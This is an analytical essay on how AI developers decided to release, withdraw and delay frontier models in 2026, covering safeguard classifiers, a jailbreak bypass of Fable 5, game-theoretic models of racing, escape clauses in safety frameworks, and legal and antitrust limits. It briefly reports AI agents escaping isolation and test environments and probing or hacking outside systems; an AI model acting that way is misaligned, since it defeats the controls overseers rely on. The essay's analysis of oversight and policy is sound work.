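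The safeguards had other drawbacks. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them by moving people from other teams. To help detect attacks, it began keeping all customer data from these models for 30 days, which some business customers disliked. The filters sent requests to the weaker model in up to 5 percent of sessions.

Defenders got less time than Anthropic had hoped. In June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By October, it had reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

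### A withdrawal nobody had planned

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

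Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass shouldn't cause a recall, and that the government hadn't followed a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass added little danger, although Anthropic ran these tests itself. Its complaint about the lack of a clear standard is fair, but its own release condition wasn't much clearer.

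On June 26 the government let a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would start adding protections against jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed their severity. A score on this scale could become a trigger agreed in advance, if governments accept the scale and someone other than the developer does the scoring.

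### What triggered each step

| Step | What triggered it | Settled beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: full release | Good test results and a popular user trial | The tests were, but not how to weigh the testers' doubts |
| GPT-4o: withdrawal | Two days of watching users and internal signals | No threshold mentioned |
| Mythos: restricted release | Hacking ability found in tests | No, chosen for this model |
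| Mythos: 150 more organisations | Anthropic's selection, after talks with the government | Expansion intended, criteria set later |
| Fable 5: general release | Anthropic's judgment that its safeguards were robust enough | In words, without a measurable level |
| Fable 5: withdrawal | A government order | No published standard |
| Fable 5: return | A new classifier and the end of the order | No |

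OpenAI assumed it would launch unless it found a reason not to, and the testers' vague unease didn't seem to be enough. Anthropic assumed it would hold back until it had built something specific, so a vague worry was a reason to wait. Anthropic's assumption slowed it down more than any number in a policy did, but lasted only as long as the executives wanted it to.

Anthropic could have made its condition harder to relax by publishing a minimum in April, such as a set number of hours in which independent testers had to fail to find a universal jailbreak. That rule would have determined whether the UK institute's progress in a brief attempt counted for or against the June launch. Instead, Anthropic itself judged the result acceptable and reported it in the launch announcement.

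## Holding back while rivals continue

Anthropic's chief executive says the company gave up part of its lead by releasing Mythos slowly. In the cap model, a fixed limit can correct a company's own bias, but the model doesn't include competitors. When there are competitors, a limit that would be good for everyone can still hurt a company if no other company keeps it.

### Two companies with a model to launch

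Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that may be dangerous. Each can hold its model back until the safeguards are ready, or launch it now. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, with A's figure first.

| | B holds | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A launches | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by launching and 3 by holding. If B launches, A gets 1 by launching and 0 by holding. A therefore gets 1 more by launching, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both launch and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

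A promise by A alone doesn't help. If A binds itself to hold, B launches and A gets nothing.

An outside penalty does help. If a regulator imposes a penalty *f* for launching, a launch is worth 4 − *f* when the rival holds and 1 − *f* when it launches, while holding is still worth 3 and 0. Holding is better in both cases if *f* is more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, launching is worth 2.5 or −0.5, so both companies hold and neither is penalized. If the regulator detects only one forbidden launch in four, the penalty has to be more than 4, because companies will also consider their chance of getting caught.

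A reward for holding has the same effect, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy for Anthropic depends on one. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, the reward would have to be worth more than 1. That is plausible for a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a safety report, but much less so for a delay of several months.

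In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### What a conditional promise needs

Each company could instead promise to hold for as long as the other does. If both promises are binding, A can no longer get 4 by launching alone, because B would launch too. A would get 3 by holding and 1 by launching, so it holds.

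This only works if each company can see what the other is doing. A public launch is easy to see, but a training run or the use of a model inside the company is not. How quickly they notice a launch also matters. Suppose the companies face the same choice every few months, and each values the next round at δ times the current one. Each holds until it sees the other launch, then launches in every later round. Holding throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), while breaking the promise is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding is better if δ is more than one third. If the other company takes two rounds to notice, δ has to be more than about 0.58.

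The promise to hold back must also be binding. A company that expects the current round to settle the race puts almost no value on later rounds, so the threat that rivals will retaliate in them doesn't restrain it, and a penalty that applies now is needed instead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators at Anthropic by November. Access alone isn't enough, though. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew it was over its own limit more than a year before it failed, but they were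 slow to act.

The game may overstate the reward for launching alone. If a company expects a reckless launch to harm its own staff and owners too, launching alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Holding is then the best reply to a rival that holds, and each company need only be confident that the other will hold. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, which suggests payoffs like these. But such a statement is easy to make, and a rival cannot check whether it is sincere.

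### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, the teams' *enmity*, is how much they mind losing.

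Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers this to losing if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is true when *s* is more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (*e*) is 1, its AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 40 percent.

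The danger can grow with more teams and with more enmity between them. The paper's most surprising result is that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the risk rises to 67 percent.

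That is compatible with the case for observable promises because the two arguments concern different kinds of information. The teams in this model learn how close the race is and cannot bind themselves. A conditional promise requires them to know whether a rival is keeping to its precautions. Publishing a company's latest test scores may therefore make a race worse, while letting outsiders inspect its safeguards makes an agreement easier to keep.

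### Three escape clauses for a careless rival

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written an escape clause for the case in which competitors are less careful.

| Company | Trigger | Who judges it | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (since February 2026) | Marginal risk plays a "major role" in its case for going ahead | Its executives, with approval from its board and trust | A comparison with competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation |
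| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from its board | That it is lowering its safeguards, and evidence that they are still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | The clause names nobody | Nothing specific to the clause |

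Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. Its framework recommends some measures to the whole industry and adds that the company's own adoption of them "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. No specific event triggers the clause, so an outsider couldn't tell when the company was relying on it. The framework also states an aim to inform governments about a model that poses a serious risk without adequate safeguards.

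OpenAI's clause has a clearer trigger. Before weakening its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stop 80 percent. OpenAI could then let its own rate fall to 85 percent if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Other companies with the same clause could do likewise. The clause limits how far safeguards can fall, since none of these companies may go below 80 percent, but it lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

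Anthropic's clause is the most demanding of the three for the executives who use it, and the only one that requires the company to describe what it has done to change the situation it is using as an excuse.

### How each company can cite the others

Marginal risk arguments can be true for every company and still be misleading. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack. Two succeed without AI, and ten succeed with access to company A's model, company B's model, or both. Neither model adds risk if the other is already available, so both companies can honestly report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they cause eight more successful attacks a year. If only one company withdraws its model, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

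xAI reasoned this way about Grok 4.20's hacking ability. Anthropic did too when it argued in June that a competitor's model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The argument is strongest when the other model is impossible to recall, because its weights are public. It is much weaker when the other company could also withdraw its model and is waiting for someone else to go first.

A fixed baseline, like the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds, avoids this circularity. Measured against a world with neither model, A and B would each have to report eight extra attacks. But a fixed baseline doesn't help much if an escape clause ties the required safeguards to what rivals do, and OpenAI's framework contains both a fixed baseline and such a clause.

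### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On November 30 Amodei published an essay that described three separate delays.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
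| Full internal use of a frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |

In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also applies the six weeks to pretraining, but the headline of Johnson's article wrongly applies them to the release of Anthropic's latest model. The pause in releases is a separate decision with no stated length.

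Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.

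Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone at the company would probably reveal it. Moving so many staff is better evidence of a sacrifice than the dates of the pause, because those people can't do their old jobs at the same time.

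### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones.

For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The game also predicts this gap, because a company will support a much stricter rule for everyone than it will adopt alone when the general rule also holds back its rivals.

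Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate what the waiting periods would achieve. Their median estimates appear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
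| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers keep waiting throughout a period of rapid progress. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the same forecasting model, the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

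Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from one it can't control, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even then, he calculates, waiting 14 days per generation would delay that model by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

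Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, gives the opposite argument with illustrative odds. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company moves quickly, and 60 percent if one of its rivals does. If the company stops and its rivals continue, a good outcome becomes less likely, but stopping might persuade them to stop too. If a general stop raised the chance to 95 percent, stopping first would be better as long as it had at least a 57 percent chance of persuading the rivals. The calculation assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, and each company can believe that about itself.

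Lifland's group wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible and the United States to seek a deal with China. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a rule that binds only American companies can safely delay them by some months, but not by years unless China also slows down.

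### OpenAI's pause and its proposal for shared limits

OpenAI had also paused training, after one of its agents escaped isolation in September. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause lasted 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*), and OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost". Unlike Anthropic's pretraining delay, this pause followed a security failure, so OpenAI had a strong reason to stop even if it cared only about itself.

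On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal includes no first limit, no one to check compliance, and no penalty for breaking the rules.

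OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's published figures start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and are below 0.8 for its latest models. Standard perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Developers would have to agree on such details before they could share a limit.

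They would also need the same test material. OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully capture what models gain by reasoning step by step. A developer near the limit could therefore make its model more capable in later training without changing its score. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help.

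*Racing to the precipice* suggests that publishing the scores carries a further risk, because it tells rivals how close the race is. So far, no binding limit accompanies the scores. Pachocki has proposed that companies check each other's safety claims. Those checks would provide more useful information, so it would be better to introduce them along with the scores.

### Did any written limit require the delays?

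No published limit required Anthropic's delays. The company had declared its AI research threshold met on November 10, but its policy no longer contained the commitment to pause. The policy's two remaining commitments to delay don't seem to have applied. One depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic could hardly have had that evidence because, the day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The other applies only if every close competitor can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

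Amodei explains that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company therefore set the standard shortly before applying it, and the essay gives no way to measure whether the company has met it. Anthropic's executives will decide in January whether they are satisfied.

OpenAI's August rule on likely security breaches may have required the company to stop the job the agent escaped from, but it didn't require the company to stop training and testing all its most capable models. No written rule determined when that work could restart.

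The 14-day wait, by contrast, is itself a fixed limit that specifies what triggers it, which use is forbidden and for how long. It is also modest, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier. Since Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, it could end it without breaking a promise. Still, staff can plan around the wait, and a former employee could say whether the company had kept to it, which no one could do for a promise to be satisfied with progress.

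### What the law can add

An outside penalty deters a company from launching only if it costs more than the company would gain. Suppose that gain is $100 million. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a hundredth of that amount. The law penalizes a company for breaking its own limit, but the company can avoid the fine by rewriting the limit first, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

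The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If it stood to gain $100 million from launching, that fine would deter it as long as it expected at least a one in six chance of paying.

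The fines enforce the EU's AI Act, while the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They decide what level is acceptable, though the Commission can question their reasoning. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover some of the most dangerous incidents of 2026.

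The US government has relied on voluntary commitments, and President Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, AI companies promised better internal controls and outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before they have common standards. The Accord sets no fine that could outweigh the gain from launching. Its auditors could still make conditional promises more credible if the companies let them report what they find.

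Amodei wants Congress to require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step as well as a public release. Johnson describes two ways Amodei considers to slow the whole industry. One is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other, which Amodei prefers because it rewards companies for building safeguards, is to block models above certain capability levels until their safeguards catch up.

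Lifland's group reasonably prefers the cap on computing power, since inspectors can measure it, whereas somebody has to judge whether safeguards are adequate, possibly while a company is complaining about a rival's launch. But a cap would give companies a reason to label capabilities research as safety work. Lifland still supports letting the government block a model, on the grounds that contested judgments are unavoidable and companies shouldn't make them about themselves.

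### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

A binding promise between rivals to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September 2026. A day after that report, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that he had suggested a joint plan might come soon. On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They cite the leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

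The central question in such a case is whether there was an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't forbid a company from slowing down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint needs more than evidence that companies behaved alike. The delays announced in November look like separate decisions, since they had different causes, lengths and dates. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so joint lobbying is much safer than a private pact.

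An agreement between the companies might violate antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to postpone launches because racing is dangerous would face a similar objection. Agreements on technical safety standards are more likely to be lawful, because they can leave companies free to compete on price and launch dates.

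The more clearly two AI companies each promise to hold back if the other does, and the better they can enforce that promise, the more it looks like an unlawful agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work needn't wait for one. Altman is probably right about sharing information on incidents or testing methods, but Amodei's caution seems justified for a joint limit on training or launch dates.

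Companies could use a waiver for safety talks to protect their profits. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may exchange, but private customers could still sue over an agreement to delay. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid that problem, because companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.
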